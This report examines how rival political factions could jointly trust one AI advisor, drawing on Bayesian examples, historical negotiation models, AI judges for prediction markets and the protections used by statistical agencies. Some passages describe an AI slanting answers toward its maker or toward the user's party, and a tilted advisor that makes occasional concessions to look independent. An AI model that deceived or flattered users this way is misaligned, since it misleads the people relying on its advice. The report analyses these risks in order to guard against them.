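# How rival political factions could come to jointly trust the same AI advisor

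## What joint trust in one advisor means, and why it is hard to get

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult when making political decisions. They may ask it whether a claim is true, how likely an event is, or what a policy would do, but they make the decisions themselves. Parties, legislators and voters can all consult one, and there is no technical barrier to two factions (organised political sides that have their own goals and distrust each other) consulting the same one. It is less clear whether both could come to rely on it. The evidence comes from forecasting, official statistics, courts and the psychology of partisanship, as well as from tests of AI systems.

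Suppose two parties are fighting over a bill to raise the minimum wage, and both ask the same AI advisor whether the increase will eliminate jobs. The advisor says it probably won't. The left-wing party concludes that the bill is safe to pass, while the right-wing party concludes that the advisor leans left. Neither has reasoned badly. They began with different opinions of the advisor, and any answer it gives about jobs is also slight evidence about the advisor itself. Another legislator might believe the answer completely and still vote no because she thinks the state shouldn't set wages.

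Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, described a shared advisor in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined a system whose honesty rival parties could check for themselves or through people they trust, and he called their ability to do so a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin". To illustrate the difficulty, he gave the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate AI companies and gets back a rule that favours the company that made it. Lukas Finnveden worked out what outsiders would need to know before they could sensibly trust such a system, first in *Project ideas*, which credits Shulman with many of its ideas, and again in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Both men were discussing AI well beyond what existed in 2024.

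People already take political questions to AI, though estimates of how many vary widely. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reported an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they were asking chatbots about that year's elections. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay on voting advice, cites a survey in which one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics, and *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites an estimate of 40% for election-related use. The pollsters asked variously about one election, the government, or politics of any kind. Few of these figures are likely to include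 the use of AI summaries above search results, which 60% of adults said they read in a survey reported by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*.

### Trust, trustworthiness and joint trust

An advisor is trustworthy if it is accurate, honest and even-handed, whether or not people trust it. In the AP-NORC poll, 7% of adults put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots tell them about the government, the lowest figure for any of fifteen sources. Whether 7% is too low depends on how trustworthy the chatbots are, which an opinion poll can't measure.

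Finnveden, in a piece published by Forethought, warns that people may trust AI findings too little or too much. A party that trusts too little can ignore a forecast that would have spared it a blunder. Too much trust is worse when two factions share the advisor, because opponents normally catch each other's errors. If both trust a system that is wrong, or that its owner secretly steers, neither has a motive to check it. This report therefore counts joint trust as a success only where the advisor deserves it.

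Few people can check directly whether an AI advisor deserves their trust. Finnveden notes that someone with their own AI laboratory could repeat a developer's key experiments, while someone without the technical basics may never be convinced on the merits and has to rely on track records or the word of an institution they trust. Almost all voters and politicians are in the second group. Who vouches for the advisor therefore matters a good deal, and Finnveden would like to see many verifiers with different political affiliations.

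Joint trust asks for more than a trustworthy system and one satisfied party. It is the state in which each faction relies on the same advisor and knows that the other does too. American federal agencies show how a source can have plenty of trust without having that. In 2024, according to AP-NORC, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans trusted the agencies at least moderately for information about the government. By 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 41% and 49%. In neither year did the agencies have a majority of both parties. (Some of the movement may have been justified, if the agencies themselves had changed.)

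Joint trust requires each faction to know that the other relies on the advisor, because accepting an adverse judgment, one that hurts a faction's own position, makes sense only if the faction expects its opponent to do the same. Suppose the left accepts an adverse judgment and drops a popular claim from its campaign. If it expects the right to dismiss the next judgment that goes against the right, the left has only weakened its own campaign.

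Shulman made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about individual politicians. When everybody knows what a credible AI recommended, a leader who follows the advice has protection from blame if things go wrong, and a leader who ignores it looks much worse. Neither effect exists if only the leader's staff trust the system, and do so privately. He also thought that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously and changed their votes because of it, the political effect could be enormous.

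Two factions can also be happy with the same product without relying on the same advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and described it as "kind of a people pleaser". Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users put identical political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a Democrat and a Republican who each find ChatGPT fair may be judging slightly different answers, while a shared advisor has to give both of them the same one.

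### Facts, values and the ground between

Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs is a difficult question of fact, but evidence can't settle whether better pay for many workers would be worth some lost jobs, because that is a question of value. Under the design rule proposed in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an AI should weigh in on factual disputes even when the user won't like the result, but when values conflict it should lay out the trade-off and leave the choice to the user. Joint trust here means trusting the advisor on facts, forecasts and the likely effects of policies, so factions that achieve it may still oppose each other for good reasons.

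Rival factions may still disagree about a lot even if they get their facts from the same advisor. When AP-NORC asked what divides Americans more, 54% chose different beliefs about how to address the country's problems and 43% chose reliance on different facts. Republicans favoured the first explanation by 62% to 36%, while Democrats favoured the second by 52% to 48%. These are opinions about the causes of division, so they can't show how much of it a common source of facts would remove. But they suggest that the parties would hope for different things from a shared advisor, with Democrats more likely to think the problem is the other side's information.

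Facts and values are also hard to separate, because an answer made up entirely of true statements can still mislead by its choice of them. Shulman's example is an outlet that reports one real misdeed after another by members of a disliked group, until readers believe the group behaves worse than others do. Selection can also produce slant, a systematic tendency of answers to favour one side. The Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and no substantial differences in sources or tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A faction could therefore fairly object to such an answer even if it accepted every sentence in it.

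### How a reasonable person comes to distrust a fair source

Partisans start out distrusting each other's facts. In the same AP-NORC poll, 73% of Democrats said that Republican campaign messages are rarely or never factual, and 66% of Republicans said the same of Democratic ones. Some of this distrust is surely stubbornness, but distrust can also grow when people reason carefully from a small initial error.

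In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, first circulated in 2018, Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang model how people come to trust news sources. People in the model can't observe the truth directly, so they judge a source by how well its reports match their own noisy experience of the world. That experience carries a slight ideological bias they are unaware of, but they otherwise reason correctly.

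A simplified calculation shows why a slight bias is enough. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect match, with negative values when they move in opposite directions. Suppose a left-leaning voter's impressions correlate 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with what the left would like to be true, and that the truth is unrelated to what the left would like. She knows about the first correlation but not the second. To rate a source, she takes its correlation with her impressions and divides by 0.2.

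An honest source that correlates 0.8 with the truth and not at all with the party line correlates 0.16 with a left-leaning voter's impressions, and she correctly rates it at 0.8. A left-leaning outlet that correlates 0.6 with the truth and 0.6 with the party line correlates 0.12 plus 0.06, or 0.18, with her impressions, so she rates it at 0.9. For a right-leaning voter with the opposite bias, the same outlet's correlation is 0.12 minus 0.06, or 0.06, so he rates it at 0.3. More reading won't help either of them, because more data only makes their estimates settle more firmly on these wrong numbers.

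Both voters in this example rate the honest source fairly well, but each rates an outlet that leans their way higher. A fair AI advisor would probably be received the same way. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang also found that disagreement can be about as large among people who see diverse sources as among people who see only friendly ones. Giving both factions the same good advisor and waiting is therefore unlikely to be enough to build joint trust.

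People may also misperceive the source itself. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same American television coverage of the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. They also disagreed about what they had seen, with pro-Arab students estimating that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and pro-Israeli students estimating 16%. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its side.

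The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong about which side the coverage favored, but not that the coverage was fair. It shows too that complaints are a poor measure of bias, since a source that annoys both sides equally may still favor one. Students who knew more about the crisis also saw more bias, which complicates any plan to have each party's best-informed specialists examine an AI advisor.

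### What a single answer does to each side

Let X be the claim that the minimum wage increase in the bill will not cost jobs. X suits the left, and everyone starts by giving it a probability of 0.5. The advisor is either honest or left-tilted. An honest advisor reports correctly 90% of the time, whether X is true or false. A left-tilted advisor always affirms X.

A faction that gives probability *h* to the advisor being honest should expect an affirmation with probability 0.9*h* + (1 − *h*) if X is true and 0.1*h* + (1 − *h*) if X is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the faction's belief in X after an affirmation is then (1 − 0.1*h*) / (2 − *h*).

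| | Trusting faction | Suspicious faction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the advisor is honest, beforehand | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Belief in X after the advisor affirms it | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Belief in X after the advisor denies it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the advisor is honest, after it affirms X | 0.82 | 0.18 |

When the advisor affirms a claim, the faction that trusts it changes its view a lot, while the suspicious faction hardly changes its view. The quarrel over the wage bill arises this way, even though neither faction has made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

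The discouraging result is in the bottom row. A tilted system would always affirm left-friendly claims, so each such affirmation lowers the suspicious faction's estimate of the advisor's honesty. If the advisor affirms two more of these claims, unrelated to X and just as uncertain beforehand, that estimate drops to about 0.05. An honest advisor can therefore lose one side's confidence just because the facts favour the other side on several questions in a row.

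If the advisor instead denies X, both factions can conclude that it is honest, because a left-tilted advisor would never deny X. The only remaining doubt is the honest advisor's 10% error rate, so they both assign a probability of 0.9 to X being false, however far apart they began.

Political scientists have long known about this effect. Randall Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that a leader who already favours a policy may do better to consult an adviser who also favours it. The adviser's approval means little, but a warning from that adviser can change the leader's mind. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, applied similar reasoning to mediators in international disputes. A mediator who cares only about peace has a motive to tell each government that its opponent is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, and a government that understands the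 motive will discount the message. A mediator on the government's side would tell it to hold out if holding out could work, so the government has reason to listen when that mediator advises a concession.

Bad news is most persuasive when it comes from a political ally. A party can use this when choosing its own advisors, but it helps much less when two rival parties share one, because a single system can't be the partisan ally of both.

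The table shows an easier case than politics usually presents, because both factions suspect the same tilt. Opponents more often fear a tilt against their own side. Suppose the right gives the advisor a 0.3 chance of being honest and otherwise suspects it of always affirming X, while the left gives it the same 0.3 and otherwise suspects it of always denying X. An affirmation then raises the left's confidence that X is true to 0.9, but the right's only to 0.57. A denial raises the right's confidence that X is false to 0.9, but the left's only to 0.57. Each answer persuades the side that wanted to hear it and barely moves the other side, even though the factions needed a shared advisor for the judgments they would not welcome.

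Statements against interest are also open to abuse. If the left-tilted system denies X 20% of the time, at random, to look independent, a denial leads the suspicious faction to put the probability that X is false at only about 0.71, compared with 0.9 without the random denials. An owner who understands how such statements build trust has good reason to arrange concessions on questions that matter little to them and save the slant for important ones. An honest advisor can't manage its record this way, because holding back findings that suit the left until it has enough that suit the right would be dishonest.

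The suspicious faction's 0.3 has to rise. If it were 0.9, the same affirmation of X would move that faction to 0.83 instead of 0.57. To get there, the faction needs evidence other than the advisor's answers to disputed questions, which it has reason to discount. That evidence could include forecasts that events have since settled or, as Shulman suggests, agreement with systems that the faction's own experts have trained for accuracy. Finnveden adds that people will accept a method more readily before they know whose side its answers will favour.

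## Choosing the questions and agreeing terms before the answers are known

Two factions that want to share an AI advisor have to decide what to ask it. If they ask whether a higher minimum wage would do more good than harm, whichever side dislikes the answer can reasonably reply that the advisor got the values wrong. The factions do better to break the dispute into smaller questions first.

The Raise the Wage Act of 2021 would have lifted the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15 by June 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2021), in *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*, estimated that in 2025 the bill would leave 1.4 million fewer people in work, a drop of 0.9%, and 0.9 million fewer in poverty. (The office, usually called the CBO, is the nonpartisan agency that costs bills for Congress.)

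The opening sentence of a *Fortune* news story by Mashayekhi (2021), *$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs*, gave both numbers. Advocates were more selective about which figures they emphasized. American Experiment, a conservative think tank, ran the headline "A $15 minimum wage will lead to 1.4 million job losses", although the article also gave the poverty figure. On the other side, the Economic Policy Institute's *CBO analysis confirms that a $15 minimum wage raises earnings* called the benefits "enormous" and said 27 million workers would gain.

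Both went further than the estimate. The 1.4 million was the average of a wide range of possibilities, with a one-third chance of losing between about zero and 1.0 million jobs and a one-third chance of losing between 1.0 million and 2.7 million. The CBO expected the bill to affect 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 and "many of" the 10 million who would earn slightly more, so 27 million is an upper limit. It also includes people who would lose their jobs.

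### Taking the dispute apart

In early 2021 the argument over the bill contained at least these questions:

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | How many workers earn less than $15 an hour now? | Existing wage surveys |
| Forecast | How many Americans will have a job in June 2025? | The official count, when it comes out |
| Conditional forecast | If the bill passes, how many fewer will have a job than if it fails? | Nothing directly, since only one of the two futures happens |
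| Value choice | Are 0.9 million fewer people in poverty worth 1.4 million fewer jobs? | Nothing; each voter or legislator has to decide |

An advisor can judge facts and forecasts, and both factions can later check whether it was right. It can only lay out the trade-off behind the value choice, including the CBO's finding that young and less educated workers would bear a disproportionate share of the job losses.

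Conditional forecasts, such as predictions of what will happen if a bill passes, are the hardest to check and the ones legislators most want. The CBO estimated that the 2021 minimum wage bill would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. Congress never passed the bill, so the forecast could not be tested. Even if the bill had passed, nobody could have counted the lost jobs, because the estimate is the difference between employment with the bill and employment without it, and only one of those can be observed.

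The wording of a conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely, that employment without the bill would be 152 million in a boom and 148 million in a slump, and that the bill would eliminate 1.4 million jobs either way. Congress would pass it with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.2 in a slump. Expected employment is then 149.8 million if the bill passes and 148.8 million if it fails. An advisor asked only for those two numbers would truthfully report a million more jobs with the bill, even though the bill would eliminate 1.4 million. The factions therefore have to ask what the bill would change with the state of the economy held fixed.

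Factions can narrow the argument further by breaking the estimate into parts. In a later explanation of its methods, the Congressional Budget Office lists three: how many workers the new minimum wage affects, how much their pay rises, and how strongly employment responds. Wage surveys and ordinary forecasts provide most of the information needed for the first two, but much of the disagreement among economists is about the third.

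The CBO's middle estimate was that a 10% rise in affected workers' pay cuts their employment by 2.5% in the short run. It had used 1.6% in 2014, and the economist Arindrajit Dube's review for the British government found 1.7%. In the eleven studies the CBO relied on most, the effect ranged from a 4% gain in employment to a 17% loss. Two parties have much less to quarrel over if they ask an advisor about this one number than if they ask about the bill.

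The factions can also turn a question about the minimum wage into a forecast they can check. If one state is about to raise its minimum wage and its neighbour isn't, the advisor can forecast how jobs in the counties along the border will compare two years later, with both sides approving the method of comparison now. The result would bear on how employment responds, though a small state increase may be a poor guide to a jump to $15 nationwide.

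Choosing which questions to ask can slant the advice as easily as choosing what to include in an answer. Questions only about job losses would favor the bill's opponents, while questions only about poverty would favor its supporters. One remedy is to let each faction submit the same number of questions and have the advisor publish all the answers together.

### Signing before the answers arrive

Finnveden argues that rival factions have to agree to give an AI advisor weight before they see its answers. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support. While that remains true, it may be possible to persuade everyone that a method is reliable and deserves weight. Once the answers are known, people who don't want to give up their opinions have a reason to deny that the method is reliable. He calls this early uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after the philosophical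 idea of choosing rules without knowing how they will affect you.

Finnveden, writing for Forethought, suggests a reason for both sides to sign: people who really believe their own views should expect a good method to confirm them. Suppose both sides think an advisor is right 90% of the time. The left is 80% sure that a bill would cost few jobs, so it expects the advisor's support with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The right is 80% sure of the opposite, so it expects support with the same probability. Both can therefore think the deal is a good one beforehand, even though one of them will be disappointed.

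A party that publicly insists on a claim but privately gives it a 30% chance of being true expects only a 34% chance that the advisor will support it, and so would rather not sign. Refusing to sign is therefore evidence of private doubt, but only slight evidence, because a party that suspects the advisor of a slant also has an honest reason to refuse.

Finnveden's argument is about incentives, and he offers no experiment to support it. It also faces a difficulty with the minimum wage, because both sides can roughly predict the advisor's answer. Party staff can already put the question to a chatbot, and certainly would before their leaders signed anything. They could also read the research and guess that a competent advisor's answer would fall near the published range. The side that expected to lose would then object to the method in advance.

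Factions can make it harder to predict which side the answers will favor by agreeing on a method for a whole batch of future questions, or by choosing questions that depend on data nobody has collected yet. However, questions whose answers nobody can guess are often ones nobody cares about yet. Finnveden hopes that people who have publicly said they trust a method while little was at stake will be more inclined to accept it later, when it contradicts them.

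The losing side may also abandon the agreement. Having signed it makes leaving more politically damaging, since opponents can quote it, but only if voters mind. The signature also doesn't bind the party's next leader. Asking a batch of questions helps here too, because a party that lost on one question but won on two others would give up those wins by leaving.

### What the agreement has to fix

A written agreement should leave as little as possible to settle after the answers are known. At a minimum it needs to fix:

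1. The wording of each question, down to the date, the population and the statistic. "Jobs lost" might mean layoffs, or it might mean fewer people in work than there would otherwise have been.
2. The sources the advisor may use, and what it should do when they conflict.
3. The model, by its dated version, since a developer can update a product without changing its name. The parties also need some proof that nobody has altered it.
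4. The instructions the model receives, including whether it may search the web, how many times it runs, and how the parties combine the results.
5. The deadlines for submitting evidence and for giving the judgment.
6. The consequence of a judgment, including any right of appeal.

The CBO's own work shows why the statistic belongs on the list. In 2019 it estimated that a similar bill would cost 1.3 million jobs, using the middle value of each uncertain input. In 2021 it switched to the average of all its simulated outcomes, which gives more weight to the chance of very large losses, and got 1.4 million. The old method would have given 1.1 million. Whether the estimated loss rose or fell between the two reports therefore depended on a technical choice that few voters would notice. The CBO gave a sensible reason for the change and published both versions, but a faction that already distrusted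 an AI advisor probably wouldn't forgive it for making the same switch after the results were known.

Choosing sources raises the same problem. Two well-known 2018 papers studied Seattle's minimum wage. The CBO used one, which implied the 17% loss at the extreme of its range. It left the other out of that calculation because that paper followed only people who already had jobs and so missed any fall in hiring. Supporters of a higher minimum wage could easily see bias in that decision. They would have less reason to if both parties had agreed beforehand which kinds of study count.

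The advisor only advises, so its judgments can't decide whether the bill passes. The parties might instead promise to stop using figures outside the advisor's range. Or, since the 2021 bill raised the wage in yearly steps, they might require a committee hearing before the next step if the advisor finds job losses above an agreed level. Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, recommend that people drafting a long-lasting agreement try to predict who will later feel injured by it, and on what occasion. Here that would mean asking each party what it would do if it got the answer it least wants.

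### Two computer models that rivals accepted

J. D. Nyhart, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already watched opposing governments accept a computer's calculations. In the 1970s the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea was negotiating what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. Developing countries wanted large payments to an international authority, while the industrial countries, whose companies would do the mining, wanted small ones. No commercial mine existed, so neither side had real accounts to cite. In 1978 Nyhart and his colleagues published a cost model of deep-ocean mining. Negotiators could use it to work out whether a mine would still be profitable under a given set of fees and royalties.

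The model came from the United States, which had an interest in the outcome, so delegates from poorer countries had good reason to be wary. In the usual account, its results were unwelcome to both sides. India had proposed a large fee payable years before a mine earned anything, and the model indicated that such a fee would prevent any mining. American negotiators, who had opposed any initial fee, learned from the model that a mine could afford one.

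In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1981) examined this case and three others and concluded that models can do some of a mediator's work when they appear independent and credible. One advantage, he writes, is that a negotiator can say the analysis "convinced" him and so change position without "conceding" anything to an opponent.

The model also needed the trust of only a few people. Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who ran these talks, took the issue from about 140 delegations to a group of some 30 experts and then to four negotiators, one from the United States and three representing the developing countries. Four people can question a model closely, but the governments they represent may not share their confidence in it. Drawing on his experience as an environmental mediator, Straus (1984) warned in *A Role for Negotiations in IIASA* that people who work through a model together may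 soften their positions, while superiors who took no part see only a new source of uncertainty.

The Law of the Sea conference ended with a split of that kind. In the 1982 vote on the finished convention, 130 countries were in favour, 4 were against and 17 abstained. The United States, under a new president, voted against, largely because it objected to the convention's system of international control over seabed mining. A cost model could help estimate what a mine could afford to pay, but it could do little to settle who should control the seabed. Sebenius had written the year before that models may prove irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

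The other precedent concerned acid rain. Sulphur from one country's power stations was damaging lakes and forests in another, and governments disagreed about who should cut emissions and by how much. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, built a model called RAINS that linked each country's emissions to where the acid fell, how much the ecosystems there could tolerate, and what reductions would cost. European governments used it to negotiate their 1994 treaty on sulphur.

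RAINS had a better claim to independence than the MIT model because neither side owned IIASA, the institute behind it. Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, describes IIASA's creation in 1972 as an attempt to build a bridge between the Cold War blocs. The membership list in *Processes of International Negotiations* includes scientific bodies from the Soviet Union, the United States and both Germanys. Governments also supplied much of the data about their own emissions and ecosystems, which made the results harder for them to dismiss. The negotiators chose the environmental target themselves and used RAINS to find the cheapest way to meet it. Several governments accepted the model but still promised smaller or later cuts than it had calculated for them.

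Nyhart and Dauer distinguish "ordained" models, which arrive ready-made, from models that the parties build together. Today's leading AI systems are ordained, since no pair of parties is going to train one jointly, but the parties can still write the questions and instructions together. The lack of transparency is harder to overcome. Experts could go through the MIT model's assumptions one at a time, and Straus thought that a shared model must be wholly transparent to its users, but no large language model is. The parties therefore have to learn through testing much of what could be learned in the earlier cases by reading the equations.

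### AI judges for prediction markets

People who bet against each other on political events have a similar problem to rival factions. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone has to rule on whether it happened. Polymarket, one of the largest, settles disputed rulings by a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, who may themselves have bet on the result.

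The rulings have caused some bitter arguments. More than $200 million went into a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by a certain date. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit, but the token holders ruled that it wasn't one. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, traders argued over whether the market should be settled by the official result or by the consensus of credible reporting. A market on the end of a US government shutdown depended on an agency's website, which staff updated a day after the president signed the funding bill.

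*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, proposes having a language model make these rulings. It was published by a16z crypto, which invests in the industry. Whoever creates a contract would record the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit. Traders could inspect these terms before betting and stay out if they disliked them. The model would later run with that prompt, and its ruling would decide who gets paid.

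This is Finnveden's agreement in advance, with two features that politics lacks. First, traders have already handed over their money, so the loser can't withdraw. Second, Hall argues that the model only has to be predictable, because traders who know its quirks will allow for them in the price. A legislature has no price to adjust, so if an advisor is known to underestimate job losses, agreeing to use it doesn't by itself make its forecasts useful to both parties.

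*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models as judges on 259 Polymarket markets that had gone through a dispute and reached a final ruling. The models were instructed to search the web for information from before the vote, and each model's verdict was its majority answer over three runs per market. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final ruling in 232 cases (90%), Qwen Max in 231, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 228, GPT-4o in 203 and a search version of GPT-4o in 185 (71%).

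These figures measure agreement with the token holders, whose judgment many traders distrust, so a model that ruled that Zelensky wore a suit would count as wrong. The differences between the models are more informative. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the ruling 47 more times than the search version of GPT-4o, so the two must have answered differently in at least 47 of the 259 disputes. If parties agreed to use "an AI" without naming it, the result in close to a fifth of such cases could depend on which model was used. The number of runs matters too, since GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64% of the markets.

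Careful wording may not prevent disputes either. Wen and colleagues also gave models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as late or conflicting reports. Factions therefore need to agree beforehand how to handle questions that turn out to have no clear answer, perhaps by cancelling them.

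Using several models instead of one improved accuracy only slightly in one test, and letting them confer reduced it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another exchange, giving them the same web sources and treating Kalshi's own rulings as correct. Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time, while a vote weighted by their stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time. When each model saw the others' reasoning and could change its answer, accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota attributes to confident wrong answers displacing correct ones.

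The vote added so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. The models in both studies came out in 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably score higher, but they could still make the same errors as each other if developers keep training on similar data.

Both studies used questions about whether something had already happened, so they are evidence about checkable facts and not about forecasts or the effects of a bill. Even on such facts, the weighted vote in Kota's study did worse on politics, getting 79% of political questions right compared with 93% of sports questions. But when the three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of all questions, they were right 98% of the time. Two factions could let an advisor decide cases like those and leave the rest to people. The rest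 would include many political questions, since the models disagreed on 24% of them, compared with 13% of sports questions.

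## Deciding who runs the advisor, with the record of statistical agencies

Once two parties have agreed on their questions, somebody has to run the system that answers them. The operator installs the model and its instructions, pays for the computing and decides when to replace the model with a newer version. A written agreement can limit those choices, but a party that distrusts its opponents will still ask who could put pressure on the operator.

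| Operator | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head | What an opposing faction would fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its board | Customers and investors | Its board | Answers that protect the business or please whoever regulates it |
| Government department | The president or a minister | The legislature | The president or minister, at will | The party in power writing the answers |
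| Independent agency | Usually the president, the legislature or both | The legislature | Usually the appointer, and only for stated reasons | A hostile appointment that lasts for years, or protections that a new majority repeals |
| Body with equal party representation | The two parties jointly | The legislature | Both parties together | Deadlock, or findings traded like votes |
| University or charity | Its trustees | Donors, grants and fees | Its trustees | Staff or donors who share the other side's politics |

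Equal representation, which may seem the obvious choice for two rivals, has worked poorly in one well-known case. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes to act. It often splits evenly, and in 2025 departures left it with too few members to act at all. An AI advisor run this way might publish nothing on the questions the parties cared about most. Equal representation probably suits smaller jobs better, such as approving the wording of questions or choosing auditors.

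No AI advisor has served two rival parties long enough to show which way of running one lasts. Statistical agencies have published politically awkward numbers for more than a century, and governments have tried many ways of interfering with them.

### How statistical agencies protect their numbers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American unemployment rate, announces the date and hour of each jobs report well in advance. Without a fixed schedule, a government could hold back a bad number until after an election. The agency also publishes its methods, so outsiders can check whether it calculated this month's figure the same way as last month's. It explains any change in method beforehand, which makes it hard to pick whichever method gives the most favorable result.

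Limits on early access stop officials from preparing excuses, trading on the news or asking for changes. The American limits are fairly loose, since the president's economists get the jobs report the evening before its release. On 1 June 2018 President Trump tweeted about an hour before the release that he was looking forward to the numbers, and traders correctly guessed that they were good. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped giving ministers its figures before publication.

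The jobs report relies on a survey of employers, many of whom reply late, so the BLS publishes a first estimate and then corrects it twice. Because these corrections are scheduled in advance, the agency can fix an error without seeming to do so for political reasons.

In the United States, fixed terms give the heads of statistical agencies very little of the protection they are meant to provide against being fired for publishing bad news. The American Statistical Association, in *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025), quotes the 1884 law that gives the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics four years "unless sooner removed". It also lists earlier cases at other agencies. In 2005 the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics lost his post after refusing to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops. In February 2025 the administration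 put the commissioner of education statistics on leave during a six-year term.

The operator of an AI advisor could copy most of these rules. It could release each judgment to both parties at the same moment and publish the model's instructions. Before switching to a new version, it could run both versions on the same past questions and publish the differences in their answers. Protecting the person in charge from being fired is harder, because that depends on the people who have the power to do it.

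### The dismissal of a commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. That afternoon Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom President Biden had nominated. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad".

Part of Trump's complaint was based on a real error. In August 2024 the BLS announced that it had overstated job growth over the year to March by about 818,000 jobs. Trump argued that McEntarfer had faked the earlier figures to help Kamala Harris win the presidency. But the agency published the correction itself less than three months before the election, which was unlikely to help Harris. McEntarfer also had little opportunity to fake the figures. According to the American Statistical Association, the commissioner has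 no role in producing the estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before their release.

Some Republicans supported the dismissal, including Senator Roger Marshall, who accused McEntarfer of issuing "cooked-up numbers". But William Beach, the commissioner during Trump's first term, called the president's complaints "totally groundless", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Brett Matsumoto, whom Trump later nominated for the job, told senators that he had never believed the agency was faking data, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026). Both men had political reasons to agree with Trump or keep quiet, so their statements are stronger evidence than a Democrat's would be.

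Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, as the replacement. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while the agency reviewed its methods, according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). The White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025 after some Republicans objected, and a career deputy ran the agency for a year.

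The Senate confirmed Matsumoto, who had worked at the BLS since 2015, on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, gives the vote as 51 to 47, but that vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so it is weak evidence of what Democrats thought of him. Hours earlier, the agency had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in several months since she was dismissed, which suggests that the staff kept publishing what they found.

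### Harm to the data and harm to belief in the data

*Trust and official statistics* (Rodgers, 2026), a review for Britain's statistics regulator, builds on an older distinction between the quality of statistics and their probity. Quality means that the figures are reliable and their weaknesses explained. Probity means that nobody has changed, hidden or delayed them to suit a policy. Trump's accusation was about probity, and *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that his administration has never presented evidence for the accusation.

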